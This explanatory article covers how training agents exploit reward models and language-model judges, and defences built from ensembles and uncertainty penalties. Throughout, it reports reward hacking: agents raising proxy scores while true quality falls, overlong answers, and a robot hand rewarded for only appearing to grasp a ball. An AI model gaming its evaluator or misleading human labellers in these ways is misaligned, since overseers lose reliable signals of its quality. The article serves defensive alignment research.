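# Ensembles and uncertainty estimates as a defence against agents that exploit models of human judges

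## How does an agent exploit a model of a human judge?

In AI training, a human model is a learned substitute for a person's judgement or reactions. Developers use one to score an agent, the system they are training or selecting, on qualities that only people can properly judge, such as whether an answer helped, whether a summary kept the important points, or whether a conversation was productive. Reinforcement learning needs a grade for every output the agent tries. People grade slowly and cost money, so developers use a human model to produce the grades much faster.

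Developers use three kinds of models of human judges. A reward model, trained on records of which answers people preferred, reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number. A language-model judge is a general-purpose language model instructed to grade or compare answers. For example, in *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues gave Google's PaLM 2 pairs of answers and asked which was better. Because the position of an answer can sway such a judge, they ran each pair in both orders, sampled eight verdicts per order and took the majority. A simulated user writes the user's side of a conversation, and its replies or closing verdict are used to score the agent.

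Besides reducing cost, replacing human judges with models prevents an agent from raising its score by manipulating people. An agent scored on live human reactions can flatter people, pressure them, or tell them what they already believe. This doesn't work when a model gives the score, because the score no longer depends on changing a real person's mind. But the agent can still produce outputs that the model scores higher than a person would. Raising the score through the evaluator's errors, without producing better outputs, is called evaluator exploitation. It doesn't require any intent to cheat, since a search that keeps whatever scores best will keep overrated outputs along with good ones.

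### From preferences to a score, and from a score to a policy

Reward models usually start from pairwise comparisons. A person reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one. To turn such choices into numbers, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, then

P(y₂ preferred to y₁) = σ(r(x, y₂) − r(x, y₁)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

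Equal scores give even odds, a lead of one point gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make people's choices as probable as possible under this formula.

The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding any constant to all the scores for a prompt doesn't change the fit. This is harmless for a single reward model but makes scores hard to compare across several models, so Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. A more serious weakness is that the comparisons constrain the scores only for the kinds of answers people compared, and the reward model extrapolates for anything else.

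The simplest way to use the score is best-of-n: draw n answers from the agent, score them all and return the highest. The agent's weights do not change, but its effective policy, the distribution over the outputs that users receive, does. The usual measure of that change is KL divergence, the average over the new policy's outputs of the logarithm of how much more probable the new policy makes them than the old one did. For best-of-n one can work it out by hand. Give each possible answer its quantile v, its rank by score among everything the agent might say, on a scale from 0 to 1. A single random draw has a uniform quantile. The best of n draws has density n·v^(n−1), since the other n−1 draws must all fall below it. The divergence between the two is

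∫ n·v^(n−1) · log(n·v^(n−1)) dv = log n − (n−1)/n.

This formula is exact when no single answer has a noticeable probability. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound in general. Its value grows slowly with n, from 1.40 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for n = 10 to 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the agent itself, so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Developers normally hold it back with a KL penalty, and the objective becomes

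maximise E[r(x, y)] − λ·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy in training, π₀ the policy it started from and λ the price of moving away. In the version that Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, describe, the training algorithm subtracts λ·log(π/π₀) from the score of each answer. The best policy under this objective has a known form, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, take as their starting point: π(y|x) is proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp(r(x, y)/λ).

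Because of that exponential, a small error in the reward model can have a large effect. If two answers have equal merit and equal starting probability, but the reward model overrates one by a point, the optimal policy at λ = 0.5 produces the overrated answer about seven times as often as the other. At λ = 0.1, a weight Coste and colleagues used in some of their runs, the ratio is about 22,000. Real training runs move towards this optimum without reaching it. The formula treats a point of error the same as a point of merit, so the penalty limits how far the agent moves from its starting policy but doesn't correct the score.

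### Why selection finds the errors

Smith and Winkler (2006) described the same problem in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Someone estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the highest estimate. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average for each option taken alone, the estimate of the chosen option will be too high on average.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option has an estimate at least as high, because it was chosen for having the highest estimate, and a true value no higher. So its overrating, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as that of the truly best option. The truly best option was not selected for its estimate, so its overrating averages zero. The chosen option's overrating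 therefore averages zero or more.

Suppose n answers are equally good and the human model scores each with an independent Gaussian error of standard deviation one. The answer with the highest error wins, so the winning score rises with n while true quality stays the same. The winner's expected overrating is the expected maximum of n standard Gaussian draws. Smith and Winkler's table gives 0.56 for two answers and 1.54 for ten. For larger n, evaluating the integral in John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives 2.51 for a hundred answers and 3.24 for a thousand. The closed-form approximation in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) agrees to within about 0.01.

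Equally good answers are the worst case, because when quality varies too, selection also raises quality somewhat. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), if a score equals true quality plus independent Gaussian noise, the expected share of any rise in the score that comes from higher quality is Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)). That share is half when the two variances are equal. The last column below applies this formula.

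| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence of best-of-n (nats) | Overrating when all answers are equally good | True gain, and equal overrating, when quality varies as much as the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.54 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24 | 2.29 |

The optimizer's curse shrinks further when the options clearly differ in quality. With three equally good options, the expected overrating is 0.85. When the options are one standard deviation of error apart, it falls to 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time. At two standard deviations apart, it falls to 0.21. These figures come from *Correction to: The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original article gave 0.22 and 0.05 instead of 0.54 and 0.21, so the curse fades more slowly than it had reported.

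Errors common to all the options also do less harm. If a reward model overrates every answer to a cooking question by the same amount, the ranking stays as it was. (Several reward models making the same mistake about one particular answer is another matter, and a much worse one for anybody who hopes to catch mistakes by comparing models.)

Random noise of this kind doesn't explain how true quality can fall while the score climbs. In the last column of the table, true quality stays below the score but keeps rising with n. A fall requires a different sort of error, which Gao and colleagues attribute mostly to the reward model's extrapolation. For example, suppose longer answers were usually better in the training comparisons, so the reward model learned that longer is better. Optimization then pushes the agent to lengths where the rule no longer holds, but the score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues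 had seen policies trained in this way give very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

### The gold-model experiments

Measuring such a fall requires the true score at every stage of optimization, and human labellers are too expensive for that. In 2022, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead took a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences, and treated its scores as the true ones. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and kept the rest for testing. Then they optimized GPT-3 agents against the proxies, with best-of-n and with reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score along the way. The gold model influenced the agents only through its labels, as a human labeller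 would.

The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first, levelled off and then fell. That last stage, where the human model's score goes up and true quality goes down, is what the literature calls overoptimization. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, Gao and colleagues fitted two curves to the gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d·(α − β·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d·(α − β·log d)

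In both formulas, α sets how quickly true quality improves at the start and β sets how strongly the errors reduce it. Best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) and has lost all its gains by d = α/β. The curve for reinforcement learning peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and declines more gently. The paper concedes that this curve cannot be right near zero, where its slope is infinite. Using d as the measure fits the Gaussian picture, in which the expected maximum of n draws grows roughly as √(2·log n). Since log n is roughly the KL divergence of best-of-n, both real gains and selected errors start out in proportion to d.

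Gao and colleagues chose these curves by trying several forms and seeing which fit, so the best evidence for them is a successful prediction. They based the best-of-n form on data up to n = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it still fit when they extended the data to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

Larger proxies had smaller β, so the gold score fell less. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Increasing the agent's size from 1.2 billion to 6 billion parameters barely changed where the gold score peaked. The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at a given divergence and had much the same effect as stopping early, though according to the paper this result may be sensitive to settings.

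The curve also implies that if developers split a run into k stages and train a new reward model on fresh labels at each stage, the final gold score should rise by β·d·log k, assuming that α and β stay constant across stages. Retraining would reduce only the loss from the β term, leaving the loss from selecting on plain noise unchanged. Gao and colleagues did not run this experiment.

Using a gold model in place of human judges leaves out one source of error. The gold model's labels agree with the gold model by definition, while a person's labels may not agree with what the person wants. Gao and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned to look as if it were grasping a ball because the judges rewarded the appearance. The advantage claimed for human models at the outset is therefore incomplete. The agent cannot mislead the labellers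 during its own training, but if they were misled when they gave their labels, the human model can still reward the agent for misleading people. Gao and colleagues also doubt that their models were capable of deliberately manipulating the proxy, and they warn against extrapolating the curves to agents that are.

### What later work changed

Coste and colleagues repeated the design with openly available models and flipped a quarter of the gold model's labels, because human annotators typically agree with each other only 60–75% of the time. Agents still overoptimized against single reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues used preferences from real people, with a larger reward model and the PaLM 2 judge as evaluators. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models that differed only in their random seeds and had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. When they used one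 of these models to select the best of n answers, it scored the selected answers much higher than models from other pretraining runs did. This is the optimizer's curse on human preference data, although the scores used for comparison also came from models.

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model, in methods that train the agent directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured the quality of such methods by GPT-4's win rates and found that Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning curve fitted these rates with half the error of a quadratic. Because the judge was a language model, this is evidence about the shape of the curve more than about human opinion.

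Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model the answers have independent Gaussian quality with standard deviation σ, and the optimizer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K. The true gain is then at most

σ·√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

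where p is the fraction of all answers that suit a given prompt. The bound combines two arguments. A policy that stays within K of one chosen blindly can gain only about σ√(2K), however good its information. And M comparisons touch at most 2M answers, so the optimizer knows nothing useful about the rest and cannot do better than the best of those it has data on. The practical advice is to let K grow like log(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one invites overoptimization.

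Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, recording the peak gold score in each case. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, while M itself explained 57.1%. Plain log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels were noisy, so the evidence for the square root is weaker than for the logarithm. Either way, protection grows slowly with more preference data. If the square-root law holds, doubling the gain means raising M to its fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The labels again came from a gold model, and the researchers leave human preferences and policy training to future work.

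If more labels help this slowly, the other option is to change how answers are scored where the human model is likely to be wrong. Developers can mark an answer down when the model has little evidence about it, for instance by scoring it with several human models and keeping the lowest score. Hahami and colleagues derive several such rules from one formula, but caution that the correction is only as informative as the uncertainty estimate behind it. An answer that the human model overrates with full confidence keeps its score. It is still unclear whether these rules remove the exploit entirely or only the part that shows up as uncertainty.

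## How are several human models combined into one cautious score?

An ensemble of k human models gives each answer k scores, but best-of-n and reinforcement learning need one number to maximise. Developers therefore pick an aggregation rule, a formula that turns the k scores into one. Every sensible rule gives about the same result when the members agree, so the choice matters when they disagree. Optimization pushes agents towards answers that the members disagree on. In reinforcement-learning runs by Coste and colleagues, the variance across five reward models grew by a factor of roughly 2.5 to 3 while the agent trained on their mean.

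Keeping only the member that does best on held-out comparisons is a poor substitute for combining them. When Coste and colleagues optimized against each of five reward models separately, the one with the worst validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with better losses did. Held-out comparisons resemble the training data, and the errors that an agent exploits mostly occur on outputs unlike that data.

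### Five rules and two answers

Write r₁, …, r_k for the members' scores on one answer. Coste and colleagues compared the mean, the minimum and a variance penalty, and Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median and a penalty based on the standard deviation:

- mean: μ = (r₁ + … + r_k)/k
- median: the middle score when the k scores stand in order
- minimum, or worst-case optimization: the lowest of the k scores
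- mean minus standard deviation: μ − σ
- uncertainty-weighted optimization: μ − λσ², where σ² is the average squared distance of the scores from μ

Here, λ is the penalty per unit of variance. It is a different quantity from the λ that weighted KL divergence in the training objective.

Suppose five reward models score two answers to the same prompt. Answer A gets 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0, and answer B gets 4.0, 3.8, 3.9, 4.1 and −1.0. Four models rate B about two points above A, and the fifth rates it three points below.

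| Rule | Answer A | Answer B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.00 | 2.96 | B |
| Median | 2.00 | 3.90 | B |
| Minimum | 1.90 | −1.00 | A |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 1.94 | 0.98 | A |
| Mean minus 0.5 × variance | 2.00 | 0.99 | A |
| Mean minus 2 × variance | 1.99 | −4.90 | A |

Averaging the members' scores makes sense if their errors mostly cancel. When one member out of five overrates an answer by ten points, the mean rises by two points, so averaging weakens an exploit against a single member without removing it. For this reason, Coste and colleagues don't count the mean as a cautious rule.

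Averaging reduces the optimizer's curse, and *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) bounds the loss that remains. When best-of-n picks the answer with the highest mean score from K candidates, that answer scores at least as high as the truly best one, so its shortfall in quality is at most the difference between the two answers' average errors. If the average error has tails no heavier than those of a Gaussian with variance v, the expected shortfall is at most 2·√(2v·log K). If five members have independent errors, v is a fifth of one member's variance, and the bound shrinks by a factor of √5, about 2.2. If all five make the same errors, v equals one member's variance and the bound does not shrink.

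The median relies on most members being right. With five members, two can be wrong by any amount in either direction, and the median still lies within the range of the other three. It is therefore robust but not cautious. In the example, it gives no weight to the −1.0, and B has its widest lead.

Coste and colleagues explain that taking the minimum prevents overoptimization as long as only one member does not overrate the answer. The minimum also has no weight to tune. When there is no exploit to catch, its drawback is that it is noisier than the mean. If five members have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation one, their minimum has a standard deviation of 0.67, against 0.45 for their mean, so an agent that optimizes the minimum selects more on noise. The minimum also lies about 1.16 points below the truth on average, but this does no harm if the shift is the same for all answers.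 The extra noise may partly explain why Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum worse than the other rules overall.

The two penalties on spread treat high and low outliers alike, so the combined score can fall when one member raises its score. Suppose all five members give an answer 2 points, and then one of them raises its score to 7. The mean rises to 3, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 2, so the mean minus standard deviation falls from 2 to 1. The variance penalty with λ = 0.5 also gives 1, which is below every individual score.

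The variance penalty also depends on the scale of the scores. If all scores double, the variance quadruples, so a λ that suits one ensemble may be far too strong for another. In the example, A overtakes B once λ exceeds about 0.24, and once λ exceeds about 1.01, B's combined score falls below −1.0, the lowest score that any member gave it. If k − 1 members agree and one scores D points lower, the combined score falls below the lowest member's score whenever D is more than k/λ. With five members, this threshold is 10 points at λ = 0.5 but only 2.5 points at λ = 2.

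Too large a penalty on the spread of scores can reverse a unanimous ranking. Suppose a third answer gets −2 from all five members. Every member scores B higher, yet at λ = 2 the third answer's combined score is −2.0 and B's is −4.90. Coste and colleagues got their best results for best-of-n with λ = 0.5 and report that most reasonable values worked well, so this reversal is mainly a risk when λ is large or the scores are widely spread.

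Whether A should win depends on how likely the fifth member is to be right. Suppose B's true value is either −1.0, the fifth member's score, or 3.95, the average of the other four. A, at 2.0, is then the better choice if the fifth member has more than a 39% chance of being right. Treating each member as equally likely to be right makes that chance 20%, which favours B. The case for caution is that the agent selected B. If it searched thousands of answers for high scores, it would be likely to find one that four members happen to overrate, so their high scores are weaker evidence than they seem.

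### Why the members need a common zero point

Taking the minimum score across reward models only makes sense if a 2 from one model means the same as a 2 from another. Training on preferences doesn't ensure this, because it lets each model shift all its scores for a prompt by its own constant. Eisenstein and colleagues note that these shifts make the minimum and the median meaningless.

Suppose one model scores answer P at 1 and answer Q at 0, and a second model scores P at 0 and Q at 3. The minimum is 0 for both answers. Adding 10 to both of the first model's scores changes none of its predictions about preferences, but both minimums then come from the second model, and Q wins by 3 to 0. If the 10 is added to the second model's scores instead, P wins by 1 to 0. In both cases, the minimum is just the score from the model with the lower offset. The mean ranks Q first in all three cases, because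 an offset in one model shifts both answers' means equally. Offsets also affect the variance, because models with different offsets give different scores even to answers that they rank identically, and the size of the difference can vary from answer to answer.

The small penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues add in training fixes the zero point. For each human comparison, with y⁺ the preferred answer and y⁻ the rejected one, the reward model maximises

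log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) − η·(r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²,

with η = 0.01. (The published formula has a plus sign before η, but a term that pulls the sum towards zero needs a minus in an objective that training maximises.) The first part depends only on the difference between the two scores and the second only on their sum, so the two needn't conflict. If the comparisons call for a difference of d, the model can give the preferred answer d/2 and the rejected one −d/2.

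A score of zero then means "halfway between the two answers that people compared", and members trained on the same pairs should roughly share this reference point. On a prompt unlike any in the training data, each member has to extrapolate where zero lies, so some offset between members may return where caution matters most. Reward models trained on absolute labels, such as whether a summary is factually correct, don't have this problem, because adding a constant to their scores would worsen their fit.

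Another way to fix the zero is to define it by an average. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) studies Direct Preference Optimization, which trains the agent directly on preference pairs. Each trained agent implies a reward. The paper assumes that the true reward averages zero over the answers in the data for each prompt. It subtracts a correction from each ensemble member's implied reward, using data that the member did not train on, and then takes the minimum across members.

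Language-model judges may differ in scale as well as in zero point. If one grades out of ten and another out of five, the minimum will nearly always come from the second. Afrin and Shihab subtract an offset from each judge's scores and divide by a scale, using a calibration set kept separate from search, training and final evaluation. They warn that replacing scores with ranks does not by itself make them safe to add up. They also note that a correction computed over a whole dataset can leave offsets on single prompts, because a judge may be lenient on coding questions and strict on poems yet average out correctly. These offsets don't change which answer to a prompt has the highest mean score, but they can change which has the highest minimum.

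### One formula behind the rules

The rules above began as heuristics, but Hahami and colleagues showed in 2026 that three of them are special cases of a single formula. The formula treats an answer's score as uncertain, with a distribution p. For an ensemble of k models, p gives each model's score a weight of 1/k. A single model can also provide p, for instance through a statistical treatment of its last layer.

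Now imagine an adversary who may replace p with any other distribution Q in order to make the expected score as low as possible, but who pays β for every unit of KL divergence between Q and p. The cautious score is what remains after the adversary's best move:

r̃ = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p) }.

To solve this, let Z = E_p[exp(−r/β)] and define Q*(r) = p(r)·exp(−r/β)/Z, which is p with extra weight on the low scores. Writing out the divergence between Q and Q* and rearranging gives

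E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q ‖ p) = β·KL(Q ‖ Q*) − β·log Z.

The last term doesn't depend on Q, and a KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide. So the adversary's best choice is Q = Q*, and the cautious score is

r̃ = −β·log E_p[exp(−r/β)].

Financial mathematicians know this as the entropic risk measure.

The price β sets how cautious the score is. For an ensemble, the average of exp(−rᵢ/β) is no larger than its largest term, which comes from the lowest score, and no smaller than that term divided by k. Taking logarithms gives

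min rᵢ ≤ r̃ ≤ min rᵢ + β·log k.

As β shrinks to zero, the formula approaches the minimum, because the adversary becomes free to put all the weight on the most pessimistic member. For large β the exponentials are nearly linear, and expanding them to second order gives μ − σ²/(2β), which tends to the mean as β grows. If p is Gaussian, this second-order expression is exact, because E_p[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). So for Gaussian uncertainty, the formula is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β).

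Answer B is far from Gaussian, and the exact formula and the variance penalty treat it quite differently:

| β | Matching λ | Exact score of B | Variance penalty on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 | 2.74 | 2.76 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.20 | −0.97 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −0.60 | −4.90 |

At β = 1, the exact score for B is lower than the variance-penalised score, because B's outlier is low and variance doesn't distinguish low outliers from high ones. As β gets smaller, the variance-penalised score falls without limit, while the exact score can't go below −1.0. The exact score also never drops when one member's score rises. For the answer with four scores of 2 and one of 7, the exact score at β = 1 is 2.22, while the variance-penalised score is 1.

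Hahami and colleagues suggest setting β equal to the coefficient on KL divergence in the training objective, which would leave no extra weight to tune. In practice the two can be far apart. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, which Coste and colleagues used in many of their reinforcement-learning runs, the matching λ would be 50, a hundred times the value that worked best for them in best-of-n. At β = 0.01, the exact formula would give almost the same score as taking the minimum. Hahami and colleagues acknowledge that β and the KL coefficient play different roles and needn't be equal, and they suggest that a freely tuned λ may compensate for variances that don't match the real uncertainty.

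The same paper shows that uncertainty alone does not justify lowering a score. Treating exp(r/β) instead as the probability that an answer is "optimal" and averaging over the uncertain r gives +β·log E_p[exp(r/β)], which is never below the mean. At β = 1, answer B scores 3.73. The pessimistic formula is cautious only because it assumes an adversary, an agent that will find whatever errors there are.

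Both versions of the cautious score are less reliable with small ensembles. If the scores are Gaussian, the relative error of a variance estimated from k members is √(2/(k − 1)), which is 71% for five members, 47% for ten and 10% for about 200. The choice of divisor also matters. Hahami and colleagues divide the sum of squares by k − 1, while Coste and colleagues divide by k. Using k − 1 instead of k raises B's variance from 3.93 to 4.91 and lowers its score at λ = 0.5 from 0.99 to 0.50.

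The exact formula errs in the opposite direction, coming out too high on average, because a handful of members will usually miss the rare very low score. Hahami and colleagues recommend the variance penalty as the default for small ensembles, though in their illustration it falls below the lowest member's score when β is small. For scores with heavy tails, they suggest rules based on quantiles, such as averaging only the worst few scores. Averaging the two lowest gives 1.4 for B and 1.95 for A.

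### What a lower bound guarantees

Nothing so far says how good the selected answer will be. A guarantee becomes possible if the combined score is a true lower bound on quality. Write q(y) for the true quality of answer y and L(y) for its combined score, and suppose that L(y) ≤ q(y) for every answer the agent could return. Let ŷ be the answer with the highest L and y* the truly best answer. Then

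q(ŷ) ≥ L(ŷ) ≥ L(y*).

The first inequality holds because L is a lower bound, and the second because ŷ has the highest L. Subtracting both ends from q(y*) gives

q(y*) − q(ŷ) ≤ q(y*) − L(y*).

The selected answer is therefore worse than the best one by at most the amount by which L underrates the best one. This guarantee doesn't depend on how much L underrates poor answers, so it is just as strong when L gives a very low score to a bizarre output that the human models can't evaluate reliably.

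Choosing answers by an ordinary estimate gives a weaker guarantee than choosing by a cautious one. Suppose the estimate of each answer's quality is off by at most Γ(y). If y* is the best answer and ŷ is the one with the highest estimate, choosing ŷ can lose up to Γ(y*) + Γ(ŷ), and ŷ may well have the highest estimate because its error is large. Choosing the answer with the highest value of the estimate minus Γ loses at most 2Γ(y*), which depends only on the uncertainty about the best answer.

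The argument also applies to reinforcement learning if we replace single answers with averages over the agent's outputs. Suppose training finds the policy that maximizes L minus a KL penalty. Its average q is then lower than any other policy's by at most the average gap between q and L on the other policy's outputs, plus the other policy's KL penalty.

The minimum of an ensemble meets the condition if, on every answer, at least one member does not overrate it. It needn't be the same member each time, and the others can be wrong by any amount. For answer B, the minimum is a valid lower bound as long as B's true quality is at least −1.0. If the fifth member is right, choosing A avoids a loss of 3 points. If B's true quality is 3.9, choosing A loses 1.9 points. The guarantee allows a loss of up to 4.9 points here, so it is weak when one member is very pessimistic.

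The condition must hold for every answer the agent can reach, which makes it hard to satisfy. Suppose each of five members overrates any given answer with probability one half, independently of the others. All five then overrate it with probability 1/32. Among a hundred answers, the chance that all five overrate at least one is about 96%. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 11 independent members for a hundred answers and 15 for a thousand.

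A small violation does little damage, because if L exceeds the true quality of the selected answer by ε, the loss grows by at most ε. When five members all overrate an answer through independent errors, the smallest error is usually modest. Large overratings shared by every member are dangerous, because taking the minimum does not reduce them and the agent has a strong incentive to find them.

The condition can also be met in a useless way, by subtracting 100 from all of one member's scores. The minimum then lies below the truth almost everywhere, so the guarantee applies, but it allows a loss of about 100 points. The minimum is also now just that member's score, so the agent can exploit that member's errors as if there were no ensemble. The guarantee needs a bound that is both valid and tight near the best answer, and without a shared zero point the bound is unlikely to be tight there.

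### The same idea in offline reinforcement learning

In offline reinforcement learning, an agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and their rewards and can't try anything new. Optimizing against a reward model is difficult for a similar reason: the human comparisons are also a fixed record, which covers some answers well and others hardly at all. Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) proved the main result on how caution helps in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*

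Jin and colleagues start with the simplest case, a choice among actions with noisy rewards, where the record contains some actions many times and others only once. If the noise has a standard deviation of one, the average reward of an action tried 100 times has a standard error of 0.1, and that of an action tried once has a standard error of 1. An action that the data barely cover may then have the highest average, even if it is a poor one. They call this spurious correlation, because the choice of action and the errors in the estimates depend on the same data. It is the optimizer's curse, the overrating of the chosen option, made worse because the least-tested options have the largest errors.

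Their remedy is an algorithm for decisions that unfold over several steps. It works backwards from the last step, and at each step it subtracts a penalty Γ from the estimated value of every action before choosing the highest. The penalty must be what they call an uncertainty quantifier: with probability at least 1 − ξ, where ξ is a small number chosen in advance, the error of the estimate is no larger than Γ for all situations and actions at once. When that holds, the loss compared with the best policy is at most

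2·Σ E[Γ],

where the sum runs over the steps and the expectation is over the situations and actions that the best policy would meet. With a single step, this is the 2Γ(y*) from above.

The bound depends only on the uncertainty along the best policy's path. In a simple setting with countable situations and no randomness, the uncertainty at each step is roughly 1/√N, where N is the number of times the data contain the best action in that situation. How often they contain other actions makes no difference. If the data include enough of the best actions, they can therefore have many gaps elsewhere, and the agent can even do better than whoever produced the data.

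Jin and colleagues also show that some of the loss is unavoidable. When rewards and transitions are linear in known features, they prove that every algorithm has some case where its expected loss is at least a constant times the same sum of uncertainties. Their method matches that limit up to factors for the number of features and the number of steps. More cautious scoring can't remove this unavoidable loss, though more data on good answers can.

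The loss grows with Γ, so the penalty should be no larger than necessary. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes later refinements of the penalty. A simple penalty for an action seen n times is proportional to the number of steps divided by √n, as if every action's outcome varied as much as possible. A better one replaces the number of steps with the estimated standard deviation of the outcome, so actions with predictable outcomes get smaller penalties. This penalty is still a valid bound and is closer to the real error.

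Reinforcement learning with live feedback adds a bonus for uncertainty instead of subtracting a penalty, so that the agent tries the actions it knows least about and learns from the results. For human models, this suggests that an answer whose scores vary widely across the models should get a low combined score while the labels are fixed, but might be worth showing to a person when new labels can be collected.

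Jin and colleagues prove that their penalty covers the error for linear problems, but there is no such proof for the spread of five reward models. The models that Coste and colleagues trained all learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the random starting values of their final layer and the order of the data. Their spread measures how much the scores depend on those two factors, and it may be much smaller than the gap between the scores and people's judgements.

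## How can a human model report its own uncertainty?

Training five complete reward models takes a lot of compute, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate uncertainty from a single network. A score can be uncertain because the reward model has seen too few labels or because the people who gave the labels want different things. How to use the estimate depends on the source of the uncertainty, because a penalty that makes sense in one case can do harm in the other.

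### Too few labels, or people who differ

Suppose a reward model gives even odds that a person will prefer answer A to answer B. Perhaps it has learned from thousands of similar comparisons that people split evenly. Or perhaps it has seen nothing similar, and the true share could as easily be 5% as 95%. To separate the two cases, count a vote for A as 1 and a vote for B as 0, and let p_θ be the probability of a vote for A if the reward model's parameters are θ. The variance of the next vote is then

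Var(vote) = Var_θ[p_θ] + E_θ[p_θ·(1 − p_θ)].

Epistemic uncertainty is the variance of p_θ, the predicted share of people who prefer an answer, across plausible parameters θ. More human labels would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness that would remain if the parameters were known exactly. If the model is certain that people split evenly, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part is 0.25. If the share is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, the epistemic part is 0.20 and the aleatoric part is 0.05. The total is 0.25 in both cases, so a reward model that outputs only "50%" doesn't distinguish them.

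Lowering an answer's score makes sense when the uncertainty is epistemic, because it keeps the agent away from unfamiliar answers until somebody labels some of them. If this lowers the score of a good answer, new labels can restore it.

Collecting labels doesn't remove differences between people. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives the example of a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most of the customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave it out, which slightly improves answers for most customers but badly hurts the students who need the money.

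Suppose 80% of customers lose one point when the assistant mentions the grant and the other 20% gain ten. The average effect is a gain of 1.2 points. But only 20% vote for the answer that mentions it, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns a 20% share into a score 1.39 points below the alternative. More data would only reduce the reward model's estimated uncertainty about that gap. The usual assumption is that one fixed score lies behind everyone's votes and that all the randomness is in the votes. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, sets this out in an appendix. Under that assumption, every member of an ensemble would converge on the same 1.39-point gap, so the ensemble would show almost no disagreement.

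A penalty on the spread of people's reactions would make matters worse. Suppose the company measured satisfaction directly and found the true average of 1.2. The standard deviation across customers is 4.4, so the mean minus one standard deviation is −3.2, and the assistant still drops the grant. Surveying more customers would leave the spread at 4.4, but it would shrink the uncertainty about the average, from 0.44 with a hundred customers to 0.04 with ten thousand. If the penalty were on that uncertainty instead, the assistant would keep the grant.

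### Small heads on a shared network

The ensembles that need the least compute share nearly all their parameters. A language model with frozen weights turns each prompt and answer into an embedding, a long list of numbers, and several small networks called heads each turn the embedding into a score. *RewardUQ* uses 20 heads, each with two layers of 128 units. The language model runs only once per answer, so producing 20 scores takes little more compute than producing one. The mean of the heads' scores is the final score, and their standard deviation is the uncertainty.

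Heads that learn from the same comparisons and embeddings may end up nearly identical. To prevent this, the training loss pulls each head's weights towards their own random starting values. Plentiful comparisons outweigh this pull and make the heads converge, but where comparisons are scarce, the heads keep some of their random differences and the spread is wide. The loss also includes the penalty from Eisenstein and colleagues that gives the heads a common zero point.

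Sharing the network limits what the ensemble can detect. If the frozen embedding doesn't distinguish an answer that solves the problem from one that only looks as if it does, no head can distinguish them either, and the spread won't reveal the error. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) reports that earlier work found limited improvement in best-of-n from ensembles of last layers.

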